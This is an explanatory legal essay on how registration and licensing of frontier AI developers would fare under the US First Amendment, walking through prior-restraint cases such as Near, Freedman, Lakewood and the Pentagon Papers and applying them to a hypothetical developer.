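# Registration and Licensing of AI Developers under the US Constitution

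## What registration and licensing each require of a developer

A registration law requires a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) to file identifying information with an agency, and officials may not refuse a complete filing. A licensing law requires the developer to get official permission before it trains or releases a model, and officials may refuse that permission, attach conditions to it or revoke it later. American law has long required companies to register before they sell securities, and has long required doctors, vaccine manufacturers and operators of nuclear reactors to get licenses.

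The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, makes AI a hard case. A language model is software that produces text, and its developer can argue that building or publishing it is a form of expression, though courts have not settled the question. If the argument succeeds even in part, a duty to ask permission begins to resemble a prior restraint (a government act that forbids expression before it occurs), which judges strongly distrust. They usually accept a duty to give one's name to an agency more readily, with exceptions. Mark and Scher (2025) consider model licensing directly in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*. They think the First Amendment may give algorithms or outputs some protection, but not enough to rule out regulation, and they add that a licensing scheme would also have to satisfy administrative law.

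A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training produces and that determine what the model does. A developer can release a model, or make it available to others, in two ways. It can host the model, keeping the weights on its own servers while customers send in requests, or it can publish the weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model. A developer can quickly shut down a hosted model, but nobody can recall published weights. State laws such as New York's target frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They single out large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliates.

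### Who may say no, and when

Legislatures use the words "register" and "license" loosely, so it is safer to classify each requirement by its effect on the developer. The relevant questions are whether an official can refuse permission, whether the developer must wait, and what happens if it goes ahead anyway.

Suppose a company called Tamarack has finished a frontier model and plans to release it on March 1 as a hosted service. The table shows how five instruments, ordered from lightest to heaviest, would apply to Tamarack in their typical forms. Real statutes mix these features and set their own penalties.

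| Instrument | What Tamarack files | When it may release | Who can stop the release | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After-the-fact notice | A short statement that the model exists, due by March 15 | March 1, as planned | Nobody, under this law | A fine for late or false notice |
| Registration | Its name, address, owners and a contact person, with updates | March 1; the release does not depend on the filing | Nobody, under this law | A fine for a missing or false filing; the release stays lawful |
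| Registration as a precondition | The same form, before release | As soon as the complete form is on file | Nobody, if the form is complete; an agency or court, if there is no form | An unlawful release, with fines and an order to withdraw the model |
| Certification by a private auditor | Test results and access to the model, for the auditor; then the certificate, for the agency | When the auditor signs | The auditor, by withholding the certificate | An unlawful release, with fines and an order to withdraw the model |
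| License | An application with test results, security measures and a safety plan | When an official grants it | The agency, by refusing, delaying, adding conditions or revoking | Fines, a shutdown order, loss of the license and, under some statutes, prosecution |

Ordinary registration and registration as a precondition use the same form, but failing to file it has different consequences. If Tamarack forgets an ordinary registration, it pays a fine and its release remains legal, whereas forgetting a registration that is a precondition makes the release itself illegal. In the Stanford essay *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues give the example of the Foreign Agents Registration Act. People who agree to act for a foreign principal must register with the Justice Department within ten days, and they may not do the covered work without registering. A willful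 violation can bring up to five years in prison. A law can therefore be severe even if no official can refuse the form.

A license requires an official to judge whether Tamarack's model is good enough or safe enough, whereas a clerk handling a registration only checks that the form is complete. Tamarack must wait for the official's decision before releasing the model, so an agency can stop the release just by leaving the application undecided. Arms export rules use registration and licensing in sequence. Manufacturers and exporters of defense articles must register with the State Department, but registration doesn't give them the right to export, and they generally need a license for that too.

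Certification is hard to classify because a private auditor decides whether to refuse it, but a statute gives the refusal its force. Much then depends on who controls the auditors. In financial auditing, accounting firms register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, agree to follow its standards and submit to its inspections. If an agency had similar power over AI auditors, and could put a lenient one out of business, Tamarack might reasonably conclude that the agency was in effect making the decision. Guha and colleagues think that certification can work as a licensing regime where officials must review the audit before the developer may deploy.

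### What each instrument is for

Registration gives the state a record of who is building what. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, calls this "legibility", a term she takes from the political scientist James Scott, and compares model registries with land registers, which let early states work out who owed tax on which plot. She argues that officials know only what companies have chosen to tell them about advanced models. She also finds it striking that the United States has no registration regime specific to AI, though New York's law has since made that observation out of date. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, note that when a corporation registers, it names an agent who can accept the legal papers that begin a lawsuit against it. Incident reports need a register too, since an agency that receives two complaints has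 to know whether they concern the same system.

A register does not by itself stop a developer from doing anything, and it works only if it is maintained. Guha and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials, whose sponsors must record results in a federal database. Late reporting could bring fines of thousands of dollars a day, but almost 55% of the sampled trials were in violation because officials had shied away from imposing the fines. But they also cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register. Both findings come from other industries, and the difference seems to depend on whether anyone checks and whether firms expect consequences.

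Licensing lets the state stop a release. Governments usually use it when they want to guarantee a minimum standard or limit an activity, and when telling the public or the regulator about a danger seems insufficient. Some proposals would license only deployment, while others would also license training, on the grounds that thieves could steal a dangerous model before its developer plans to release it. *Check Before Launch*, from the think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory vetting of frontier models before release because a laboratory can leave a voluntary scheme at any time.

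*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, argues that even developers with full access to their own models cannot predict or eliminate failures such as hallucination (confident false statements), so a government certificate of safety would give false assurance. It adds that established companies can absorb the cost of approval much more easily than start-ups can. The false-assurance argument is strong against a certificate that a model is "safe" in general. It is weaker against a license that depends on one or two narrow tests, such as whether the model gives real help to somebody making a pathogen, because passing such a test need not imply anything about hallucinations. The cost argument applies to both the certificate and the license.

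Guha and colleagues also worry about cost, and their assessment is the most systematic of the group. For each of four proposals (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing), they ask whether the technology to comply exists and whether government has the staff and authority to enforce the rule. They also ask whether the rule would reduce the harm it targets, and which other goals it would undermine.

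All four approaches have problems. Unlike registration, which informs the government, disclosure informs the public. A disclosure rule can demand facts that nobody knows how to measure. It can also cost so much to comply with that it works as a license or a ban. A register needs a clear rule about which models belong on it, and the authors doubt that anyone can write one in terms of dangerous capabilities. Researchers have no agreed way to measure those capabilities, and a developer can add more after release. If the rule is too broad, the agency will receive more filings than it can handle. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, held over 120,000 of them when the essay appeared.

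Licensing has these problems and others. Officials need standards before they can grant or refuse a license, and standards are easiest to write for a product with a known use, such as a car, which can be tested in a simulated crash. A general-purpose model has no single use to simulate. Developers also change deployed models often, sometimes to fix a fault, so the agency has to decide which changes are big enough to need a new license. The Food and Drug Administration, which had approved over 500 medical devices containing AI by October 2022, has begun to explore plans that let it and a maker agree on certain future changes in advance. The essay expresses doubt that the FDA's methods would suit frontier models, and notes that standard drug applications took a median of 10.1 months to review in 2018.

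Auditing also depends on agreed standards. New York City twice delayed enforcing its law on bias audits of hiring software after receiving many comments and questions about what an audit had to contain. The essay ends by recommending adverse event reporting, in which developers and users tell the government when something goes wrong, and advising against a new super-agency for AI. Its description of the technology dates from 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, and is now outdated, but its points about staffing, standards and updates are much less so.

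All of these instruments need a rule about who must comply, and the usual rule counts the operations used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think this is a poor measure and is getting worse. They discuss SB 1047, a California bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. That month OpenAI released a first version of o1, which gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from extra computation when answering. It also released o1-mini, a smaller version that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Counting operations is also difficult. It is unclear whether a developer should include the computation that generated its synthetic training data, or whether the repeated part of a training run counts twice if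 the run fails and restarts from an earlier point.

Some would rather identify the developer, for example by its annual spending on AI research. State laws that combine a computing threshold with a revenue threshold partly do this. A badly drawn threshold is a nuisance under registration, because a company may file an unnecessary form or avoid filing one it should have. Under licensing, the threshold determines whether a company may release its model without government permission.

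### Registries that exclude licensing

Several proposals for a model registry explicitly exclude licensing. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed that developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4 should describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a government registry. The filing would be confidential, the developer would keep the weights, and registration would not necessarily impose any other requirement. A year later, McKernon and colleagues proposed a more detailed version in which developers would register before deployment and review their entries twice a year, and an agency could fine them a percentage of annual turnover for failing to comply. They reject both licensing and mandatory standards for the registry, mainly because safety testing is too immature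 for officials to know what to require, though they accept that a registry might one day support a separate licensing system.

On the scale above, both proposals make registration a precondition. Hadfield and colleagues would make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model. Business customers would have to check that a model is registered before buying it, much as an employer checks that a new employee may legally work. This would spare the agency a lot of policing, but a developer without a registration would immediately lose its market.

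The power to revoke a registration makes the "no licensing" promise harder to keep. In the 2023 proposal, de-registration is a penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosure. That is fairly consistent with a registration law, because the developer is penalized for failing to do what the law requires and can presumably correct the failure by disclosing fully and truthfully. Hadfield goes further in 2026. Registration would still require no tests or standards, but it could serve as an "off-switch" that lets officials suspend a registration and quickly halt deployment if they detect a serious enough risk. Her example is one developer disclosing a dangerous capability that other developers have not yet evaluated in their own models.

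In the Tamarack example, the company has filed a complete and honest form when a rival reports something alarming about a similar model. An official suspends Tamarack's registration, and its customers must stop using the model that day. Tamarack did not need permission on March 1, but an official can now block its model based on a judgment about it. This is a power to revoke, which is a feature of licensing. A legislature could narrow that power by setting definite grounds for suspension and requiring a quick hearing before a judge, and Hadfield does say that legal design questions remain open. Without such limits, her scheme would let developers start without approval but subject them to licensing afterwards.

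### What "notification" and "filing" mean abroad

The European Union's AI Act requires notice rather than prior approval, but it also gives the European Commission power to take a model off the market. Under Article 52, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the legal threshold or the provider learns that it will. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American figure. Article 52 does not require the provider to wait for an answer before releasing the model. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds this threshold. If the Commission disagrees, the model is subject to extra duties but stays on the market. However, Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model,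 and Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

China's filing rule for generative AI appears to be stricter in practice than on paper. Article 17 of its 2023 interim measures requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and complete an algorithm "filing". The filing procedure comes from earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, under which a provider has ten working days after starting the service to submit its details, and officials must record the filing if it is complete. McKernon and colleagues similarly describe the Chinese registry as a duty to report basic data within ten days of publication. According to press accounts of chatbots, however, officials put politically sensitive questions to a model before they issue a filing number, and companies hold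 back the public launch until they have one. The text of the rules does not say this, so the evidence is limited to reporting about practice. If the reports are right, the filing is a license, because officials can refuse it and developers must wait for it.

American usage also blurs the two terms. A manufacturer must "register" a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency, but by the three questions this is a license, because the agency evaluates the costs and benefits of the pesticide's use before it approves the registration.

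### The constitutional terms

The First Amendment binds Congress directly and the states through the Fourteenth Amendment, but it does not bind private companies acting on their own. If a cloud provider declines to host Tamarack's model, Tamarack may have a contract claim but not a First Amendment claim. An auditor that refuses to approve the model is also a private party, but if a statute requires the auditor's signature before release, Tamarack can challenge the statute.

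How hard a court then looks at the law depends on what the law does to speech. If it does nothing to speech, the government needs only a rational reason, and nearly all business regulation passes. Above that minimum there are three levels that matter here:

- **Intermediate scrutiny** asks for an important government interest that has nothing to do with suppressing speech, and for a law that does not burden substantially more speech than it needs to.
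- **Exacting scrutiny** applies to some kinds of compelled disclosure, meaning legal duties to state information to the public or to the government. It asks for a substantial relation between the demand and a sufficiently important interest, and for narrow tailoring, though the government need not choose the least restrictive means available.
- **Strict scrutiny** asks for a compelling interest and a law that restricts no more speech than that interest requires. Few laws survive it.

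How a law is classified depends largely on whether it is content-neutral, meaning that it applies regardless of what anyone says and has a justification unrelated to the message. A duty to register every model above 10^26 operations looks neutral, since the count doesn't depend on the content of the model's output. A license that officials must refuse to any model able to explain how to culture a pathogen is more open to challenge, because a developer can argue that it singles out a subject. Whether that argument succeeds depends on whether a model's capability is speech.

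Finally, a challenger has to choose between an as-applied challenge and a facial one. In an as-applied challenge, Tamarack would argue that the law is unconstitutional in its own case, perhaps because it wants to publish weights along with a research paper. If it won, the law would stay in force for others. In a facial challenge, it would attack the law as a whole, which is usually much harder. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state regulation of social media, the Supreme Court held that a facial challenge under the First Amendment succeeds only if the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A developer that wanted a court to strike down an entire registration law would therefore have to account for every kind of company the law covers, including those that only sell a hosted service and do not want to publish anything.

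## When a licensing requirement is a prior restraint

Facial challenges usually fail, but challenges to licensing laws that cover speech are an exception. If a law requires an official's permission to speak and does not properly limit the official's discretion, a speaker can challenge the whole law without first applying for a license. Someone prosecuted for speaking without a license can also raise the law's faults as a defense. The Supreme Court allows this because it treats such laws as prior restraints and presumes them unconstitutional. The presumption is heavy, but governments sometimes overcome it, and what they must prove depends mostly on what the official gets to decide.

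### Why judges distrust permission more than punishment

For much of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, an English printer needed official approval before publishing a book. John Milton attacked the system in *Areopagitica* (1644), and Parliament let the last licensing statute lapse in 1695. In 1769 the jurist William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* trained generations of American lawyers, described freedom of the press as "laying no previous restraints upon publications". People could print what they liked, but they could be punished afterward if it was libelous or otherwise illegal.

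American judges came to think this definition too narrow, because the press would have little freedom if the government could jail people for harmless publications. But they kept Blackstone's hostility to restraints in advance, and in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to a law that did not mention licenses. A Minnesota statute let a judge close any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. *The Saturday Press*, a small Minneapolis paper, had claimed over nine issues in 1927 that a Jewish gangster controlled the city's gambling and that the police chief was involved in graft. The county attorney, whom the paper had also attacked, obtained an order that closed it and barred its publishers from producing anything similar. Under the statute, a publisher could defend himself only by proving that his charges were true and that he had printed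 them with good motives and for justifiable ends.

Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for a five-justice majority, looked at how the statute worked in practice. A publisher who had lost once would have to satisfy a judge about the character of any new paper, or risk up to a year in jail for contempt of court. Hughes called this "the essence of censorship". He did not say the articles were true or harmless, and he noted that officials could still sue for libel. He also allowed exceptions, so that in wartime, for instance, the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops. It could also act against obscenity and incitement to violence.

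Seven years later, the Court considered a permit requirement in *Lovell v. City of Griffin* (1938). Griffin, Georgia, required the city manager's permission to distribute literature of any kind. Alma Lovell handed out religious tracts without applying, because she believed that asking would disobey God, and she was sentenced to fifty days in jail unless she paid a $50 fine. The Court held the ordinance void on its face. It covered every pamphlet, at every time and place, and was not limited to obscene material or to practical problems such as litter. The fact that it regulated only distribution, not printing, did not save it, because a right to print is worth little without a right to circulate.

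Justice William Brennan, who wrote the Court's opinions in both *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) and *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), gave several reasons why licensing speech in advance is more dangerous than punishing it afterward, though the threat of prison can silence people too. A prosecutor has to start a case and prove it, whereas a speaker who needs a license has to persuade an official, and must stay silent if the official does nothing. A censor is also likely to give free expression less weight than a judge would, because the censor's job is to censor. By 1965 Maryland's highest court had reversed the state film board in every reported case. People who need an official's goodwill may also soften what they say to keep it, and courts cannot review that self-censorship because there is no refusal to appeal.

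One advantage of asking permission is that it gives the speaker certainty, which a vague criminal law does not. In *Freedman* the Court suggested that a state could let distributors submit a film early and settle any dispute well before it opened, so that the cinema could safely advertise. Justices William Douglas and Hugo Black would have rejected even this arrangement, because they thought all censorship unconstitutional, however quick. The majority did not go that far, and most of the later law concerns how a permission system must work to be constitutional.

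### Discretion without standards

Courts look for two defects in particular. One is unbridled discretion, which *Lakewood* addresses. Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, had banned all private structures on public property. After a federal court ruled against the ban, the city allowed coin-operated newspaper racks on the sidewalk if the publisher obtained an annual permit from the mayor. The mayor had to give reasons for a refusal, and could attach any terms he thought "necessary and reasonable". The Cleveland *Plain Dealer* sued without applying for a permit. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper by four votes to three, with two justices not taking part.

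The majority identified two dangers. The first was that a newspaper that depended on street sales might endorse the mayor before an election, or stop criticizing him, to get its permit quickly. The second was that if the mayor refused a paper because of its politics, this would be hard to prove. Without written standards, he could find a respectable reason afterwards, and a judge would have nothing to compare it with.

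The city argued that the mayor would refuse permits only for reasons of health, safety or welfare. The Court would not presume this, and required such limits to appear in the text of the law, in a binding interpretation by a court or agency, or in a well-established practice. Requiring the mayor to state his reasons was not enough, and neither was the possibility of quick court review, which cannot substitute for a standard. The city also argued that because it could ban all newspaper racks, it could allow only some. The Court was willing to assume that a total ban would be lawful, but rejected the argument because selective permission, unlike a total ban, lets an official choose who speaks.

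In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), a case about a civil rights march, the Supreme Court called for licensing standards that are "narrow, objective, and definite". A rule that a newspaper rack must leave five feet of clear sidewalk would easily meet that test, but a rule that the rack must serve the public interest would not. Many real standards fall between these two, and courts then tend to ask whether a judge could tell a correct refusal of a license from an incorrect one.

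The doctrine covers a discretionary license only if the law has a close enough connection to expression, or to conduct commonly associated with expression, to create a real risk of censorship. The Lakewood majority contrasted old cases about coal mines, railroads and dairies, which allowed only as-applied challenges, with cases about leaflets, parades and film censorship, which allowed facial ones. The Lakewood ordinance had the necessary connection because it was aimed at newspapers and required a new permit every year, which let the mayor judge each publisher by what it had already printed. The concern about annual renewal seems to apply equally to a license that officials can revoke, because the holder has the same reason to avoid displeasing them.

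### Delay without a prompt court ruling

The other defect is delay. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film except newsreels to a board of censors, which approved those that were "moral and proper". *Freedman v. Maryland*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, describes how Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore theater owner, set up a test case with a film distributor. Freedman refused to submit *Revenge at Daybreak*, a French film to which nobody objected. Maryland admitted that it would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway.

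The statute gave the board no deadline. If the board rejected a film, the cinema had to appeal, and could not show the film in the meantime. Only one reported case gave any idea of how long this took, with four months for the first ruling and six for the final one. The Court reversed Freedman's conviction and set out three safeguards that a film censorship system must contain:

- **A short, fixed deadline.** The censor must either issue the license or go to court within a brief period that the law specifies. Any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the existing situation, and must last no longer than sound judicial procedure requires. This stops officials from suppressing a film by leaving the application unanswered.
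- **A prompt and final court decision.** A refusal can discourage a cinema even while a case is pending, and by the time the cinema wins, the best moment to show the film may have gone. The law must therefore ensure that a judge decides quickly.
- **The burden on the government.** The censor must start the lawsuit and prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. Otherwise many cinemas would simply give up, since no single film earns enough in one town to pay for a long case.

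The Court declined to set rigid time limits, but it pointed to a New York procedure for obscene books that provided a hearing within one day and a decision within two days after that. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), it rejected a film ordinance under which the administrative process took 50 to 57 days before the city went to court.

These rules are procedural. They get a dispute before a judge quickly but do not expand what the government may forbid, so a government that follows all of them still has to win its case. Maryland could have given its board a two-day deadline and sued over every film the board disliked. It would have lost most of those suits, because the board's standards covered much more than obscenity and other unprotected speech.

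### Licenses that do not judge content

Most licenses are unlike film censorship, and the Court has relaxed the *Freedman* rules for officials who do not assess what anyone wants to publish. It first did so in *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned a city ordinance requiring "sexually oriented businesses", including adult bookstores and cinemas, to obtain licenses. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that such a scheme needs a reasonable deadline for a decision and the possibility of prompt court review, but she did not think the city should have to go to court or carry the burden of proof.

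She gave two reasons. First, Dallas looked at an applicant's general qualifications and did not review any book or film. Second, an owner whose whole business depends on a license has every incentive to sue, unlike a distributor with one film in one town. Only two justices joined this part of her opinion. Three others thought that *Freedman* applied in full, so six agreed on requiring at least the deadline and the court review. Writing for those three, Brennan pointed out that the Court had recently applied *Freedman* to professional charity fundraisers, whose entire livelihoods were also at stake. His example is a good answer to her point about incentives but does less to answer her point about content, which has mattered more in later cases.

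The ordinance failed even under the relaxed test. It required the chief of police to approve a license within 30 days, but he could not do so until the health department, the fire department and the building official had approved the premises, and none of them had a deadline. The city responded that it gave applicants the inspectors' telephone numbers, but O'Connor concluded that Dallas could still postpone a license indefinitely, despite the 30-day limit.

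In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), the Court held that prompt judicial review of a license denial requires a prompt decision as well as prompt access to a court. Littleton, Colorado, gave its officials about 40 days to decide whether to license an adult bookstore, and listed eight grounds for refusal, such as giving false information, failing to pay taxes or having certain recent convictions. Z.J. Gifts opened a store where the zoning rules did not allow one and sued instead of applying for a license. The city argued that prompt access was enough, however long the judge then took. The Court rejected that argument but held that Colorado's ordinary court procedures were sufficient, because judges could speed up a case where necessary and an applicant could still complain about an actual delay.

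Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion for the Court relied heavily on the eight grounds being objective, unrelated to the contents of the store, and easy for a judge to check. They were also unlikely to keep any particular book out of Littleton, because some other store would qualify and could sell it. That last argument would not apply to a license that determines whether a particular work may appear anywhere. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote separately that the mere possibility of a quick ruling may be enough when a city applies neutral criteria, but not when a censor decides.

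*Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) relaxed the *Freedman* requirements furthest. Chicago required a permit for events of more than fifty people in its parks, and a group that held rallies for the legalization of marijuana challenged the rule. The park district had 14 days to decide, could extend that by another 14, and could refuse only on thirteen listed grounds. It had to explain a refusal in writing, and the applicant could appeal within the district and then to a state court. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, held that *Freedman* did not apply to a content-neutral permit to use a public place. The rule covered picnickers and soccer players as well as political activists. Such a scheme needs only standards adequate to guide the official and allow effective court review.

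The group had also complained that Chicago "may" refuse a permit on a listed ground but did not have to, so officials could waive the rules for speakers they liked. Scalia agreed that such favoritism would be unconstitutional, but left it for a case in which somebody could show a pattern of it. He trusted officials more than Brennan had in *Lakewood*, which is understandable, since Chicago had given its officials a list of reasons for refusing a permit and Lakewood's mayor had none.

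The table compares the rules for Maryland's film board, for the adult business licenses in Dallas and Littleton, and for Chicago's park permits.

| What the official decides | Standards | Time limit for the official | Court ruling | Who must sue and prove the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a particular film may appear | Definite, and confined to unprotected speech | Short and fixed | Prompt and final, with special speed | The government |
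| Whether an expressive business qualifies | Objective and unrelated to content | Reasonable and fixed, including inspections | Prompt, though ordinary procedure usually suffices | The applicant |
| Who may use a public place, and when | Adequate to guide the official | Not settled; Chicago's limit was 28 days | Effective review, with no special timetable | The applicant |

### A procedure for testing a license

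A reader can apply these cases to a new licensing law by working through the following questions in order.

1. Does the law make expression, or something people commonly do in order to express themselves, wait for an official's approval? If it does not, the prior restraint cases do not apply. Registration has its own line of cases, including *Thomas v. Collins* (1945) and *Watchtower v. Village of Stratton* (2002).
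2. Could a judge tell from the law whether a refusal was correct? If the grounds are missing or too loose for that, the license fails for unbridled discretion, and neither a deadline nor a quick appeal will rescue it.
3. Must the official look at what the speaker wants to publish, and judge it? If so, the law needs all the *Freedman* safeguards. The government must also be able to show in court that the Constitution does not protect the speech, or that some exceptional danger justifies stopping it.
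4. If the official does not judge content, how long could the whole process take? Add up every inspection, consultation and internal appeal. For a license to run an expressive business, one step without a time limit is enough to sink the scheme.
5. Can a rejected applicant get a reasonably prompt decision from a court? Ordinary procedure will usually do if the criteria are neutral and easy to check.
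6. Does the rule itself restrict too much speech? Even a perfectly administered, content-neutral permit has to pass intermediate scrutiny. A city could run a fair and rapid system for issuing two parade permits a year, and still lose because two is too few.

The order matters because a city's lawyers often start with the deadline, which is easy to add. Removing unbridled discretion is harder because the legislature has to decide what it wants officials to refuse.

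### One ordinance in three drafts

Suppose a city wants to license cinemas because crowded rooms are a fire risk. Rosa Lind plans to open one with sixty seats and show political documentaries, including one about the mayor. The city attorney writes three drafts of the licensing law.

The first draft requires the city to issue a license if the building has two exits, complies with the fire code and has no unpaid taxes. These standards are excellent, but the draft still fails under *FW/PBS* because it sets no time limit. An inspector who dislikes the documentary about the mayor could put off the visit indefinitely, and Lind would have no refusal to appeal. A promise from the city to act quickly would not fix this, just as giving applicants the inspectors' telephone numbers did not fix Dallas's ordinance.

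In the second draft, the city manager must decide within 20 days and may refuse a license that "would not serve the public welfare". Lind will get a prompt answer, but if it is no, she cannot show whether the manager refused because of concerns about fire or about the mayor. The draft therefore fails under *Lakewood*. Adding an appeal to a judge within a week would not help, since the judge would not know what "the public welfare" excludes either.

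The third draft combines the standards of the first with a 20-day deadline for the whole process, including inspections. The manager must issue the license if the building qualifies and must explain any refusal in writing. A court can overrule the manager under the state's ordinary procedure. This draft should survive a facial challenge under *Littleton*. If the city refuses the license, Lind must bring the case herself and show that her building meets the standards. She could still object if the court took a year to rule.

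The third draft would create a board of censors if the council added one requirement, that the manager approve each film as "suitable for families". The city would then have to go to court itself to stop a film, and it would usually lose, because the First Amendment protects many films that are unsuitable for families.

The first draft would be harder to judge if the ordinance covered rallies in a park instead of cinemas. Chicago's ordinance had a deadline, so the Court in *Thomas* did not have to decide whether a content-neutral permit needs one. A federal appeals court held in *Granite State Outdoor Advertising v. City of St. Petersburg* (2003), a billboard case, that such a permit does not always need a deadline. A challenger could cite O'Connor's reasoning in *FW/PBS* that an official with unlimited time has as much power to suppress speech as one without standards. That reasoning seems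 right for a rally, which often has to take place on a particular day, but less obviously right for a billboard.

### Court orders against publishing secrets

An injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, can also be a prior restraint, as *Near* showed. To get one, the government has to identify a particular publication, sue the publisher and persuade a judge, whereas a licensing law silences everyone until an official approves. But an injunction is more dangerous to disobey. Lovell and Freedman could break the law and then challenge it. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Court upheld the punishment of civil rights marchers who had defied an injunction. Two years later, though, in *Shuttlesworth*, it threw out a conviction under the city's parade permit ordinance.

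The best-known case is *New York Times v. United States* (1971). The *Times* had begun publishing extracts from the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of American policy in Vietnam, and the *Washington Post* soon followed. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop them, arguing that further publication would damage national security. Seventeen days after the first article, the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court said only that the government carried a heavy burden and had not met it.

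The justices wrote separately, so it is hard to say exactly what the government would have had to show. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, rejected the injunctions because he could not say that disclosing any of the documents would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Brennan would have required proof that publication would inevitably and directly cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea, an example from *Near*. White and Justice Thurgood Marshall also stressed that Congress had not authorized injunctions of this kind. White added that the government might still be able to prosecute the newspapers after publication.

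The government did better in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), which concerned technical information. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and relied on published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling public debate about nuclear weapons. Federal trial judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the technical parts of the article.

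Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers case on several grounds. The Pentagon Papers were historical documents, while the magazine's article described a weapon and might help a medium-sized country build one faster. He compared publishing it to publishing troop movements in wartime. The case also fell under a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, no matter who works it out, and lets the government seek an injunction against its disclosure. Warren did not think readers needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He also thought that ruling wrongly for the magazine could be far worse than ruling wrongly for the government, because publication might contribute to a nuclear war.

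Warren concluded that the government had met Stewart's test and the statute's requirements. This is the most doubtful part of his decision. A country that read the article would still have needed a large industrial program and probably years of work, so the damage was hardly immediate in the ordinary sense. He seems to have accepted a distant harm because it could be so large. If other courts did the same, the government could more easily block publications about pathogens or about methods for building dangerous AI systems, where the feared harm is also enormous and its timing uncertain.

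*Progressive* is weak authority for doing so, however, because it was a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge. While the appeal was pending, a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine then printed the article, and no higher court decided whether Warren had been right. The episode also showed that an injunction against publishing technical secrets achieves little if others can work out the same thing, since it binds only the people named in it and those acting with them.

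Mark and Scher build on these cases in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) to discuss two proposals. The first would classify dangerous AI research, with the Atomic Energy Act as precedent. They call this a "classic" prior restraint and think the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That wording comes from Stewart's opinion, which only one other justice joined, so a court could choose a stricter or looser test. The second proposal would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Mark and Scher call this an "administrative" prior restraint and expect courts to permit it, partly because the approval process would include procedural protections.

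The distinction is useful, but calling a requirement "administrative" does not settle which test applies, because Maryland's film board was an administrative agency too. If officials only checked whether a developer had locked its servers and completed specified tests, the adult business cases would be a fair comparison, even if release counts as speech. If officials refused approval because of what a model might tell its users, a court could reasonably regard them as censors. The government would then have to follow the full *Freedman* procedure and ultimately prove either that the First Amendment did not protect the material or that the danger was of the kind Stewart described.

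## How courts have treated registration and identification duties

Registration avoids the defect that invalidated Lakewood's newspaper permits, because an official who must accept every complete form cannot favor friends or stall critics. The Supreme Court has nevertheless struck down several laws that required speakers to do little more than give their names. It has also upheld registration and disclosure rules for lobbyists, foreign agents and groups that pay for election advertising. The Court has never stated a single test for all of these cases, and some of the opinions are hard to reconcile, so the outcome depends heavily on the facts.

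### Registering before speaking

The leading early decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Collins* (1945). A 1943 Texas law required paid union organizers to get a card from the secretary of state before asking anyone to join a union. Applicants gave their name, union affiliation and a copy of their credentials, and the secretary had to issue a card to anyone who complied in good faith. Between August, when the law took effect, and late September, Texas issued 223 cards. It returned 40 or 50 incomplete applications, most of which were approved on resubmission, and gave no final refusals.

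R. J. Thomas, the president of the United Automobile Workers, came from Detroit to address oil workers near Houston who were about to vote on a union. The state's attorney general obtained a court order forbidding him to recruit without a card, and Thomas received it about six hours before the meeting. To test the law, he invited an audience of about 300 people to join the union, then invited one man, Pat O'Sullivan, by name. A Texas judge sentenced him to three days in jail and a $100 fine for contempt. Thomas could still contest the law after defying the order, unlike the marchers in *Walker*, because the Texas Supreme Court had ruled on the statute despite his defiance.

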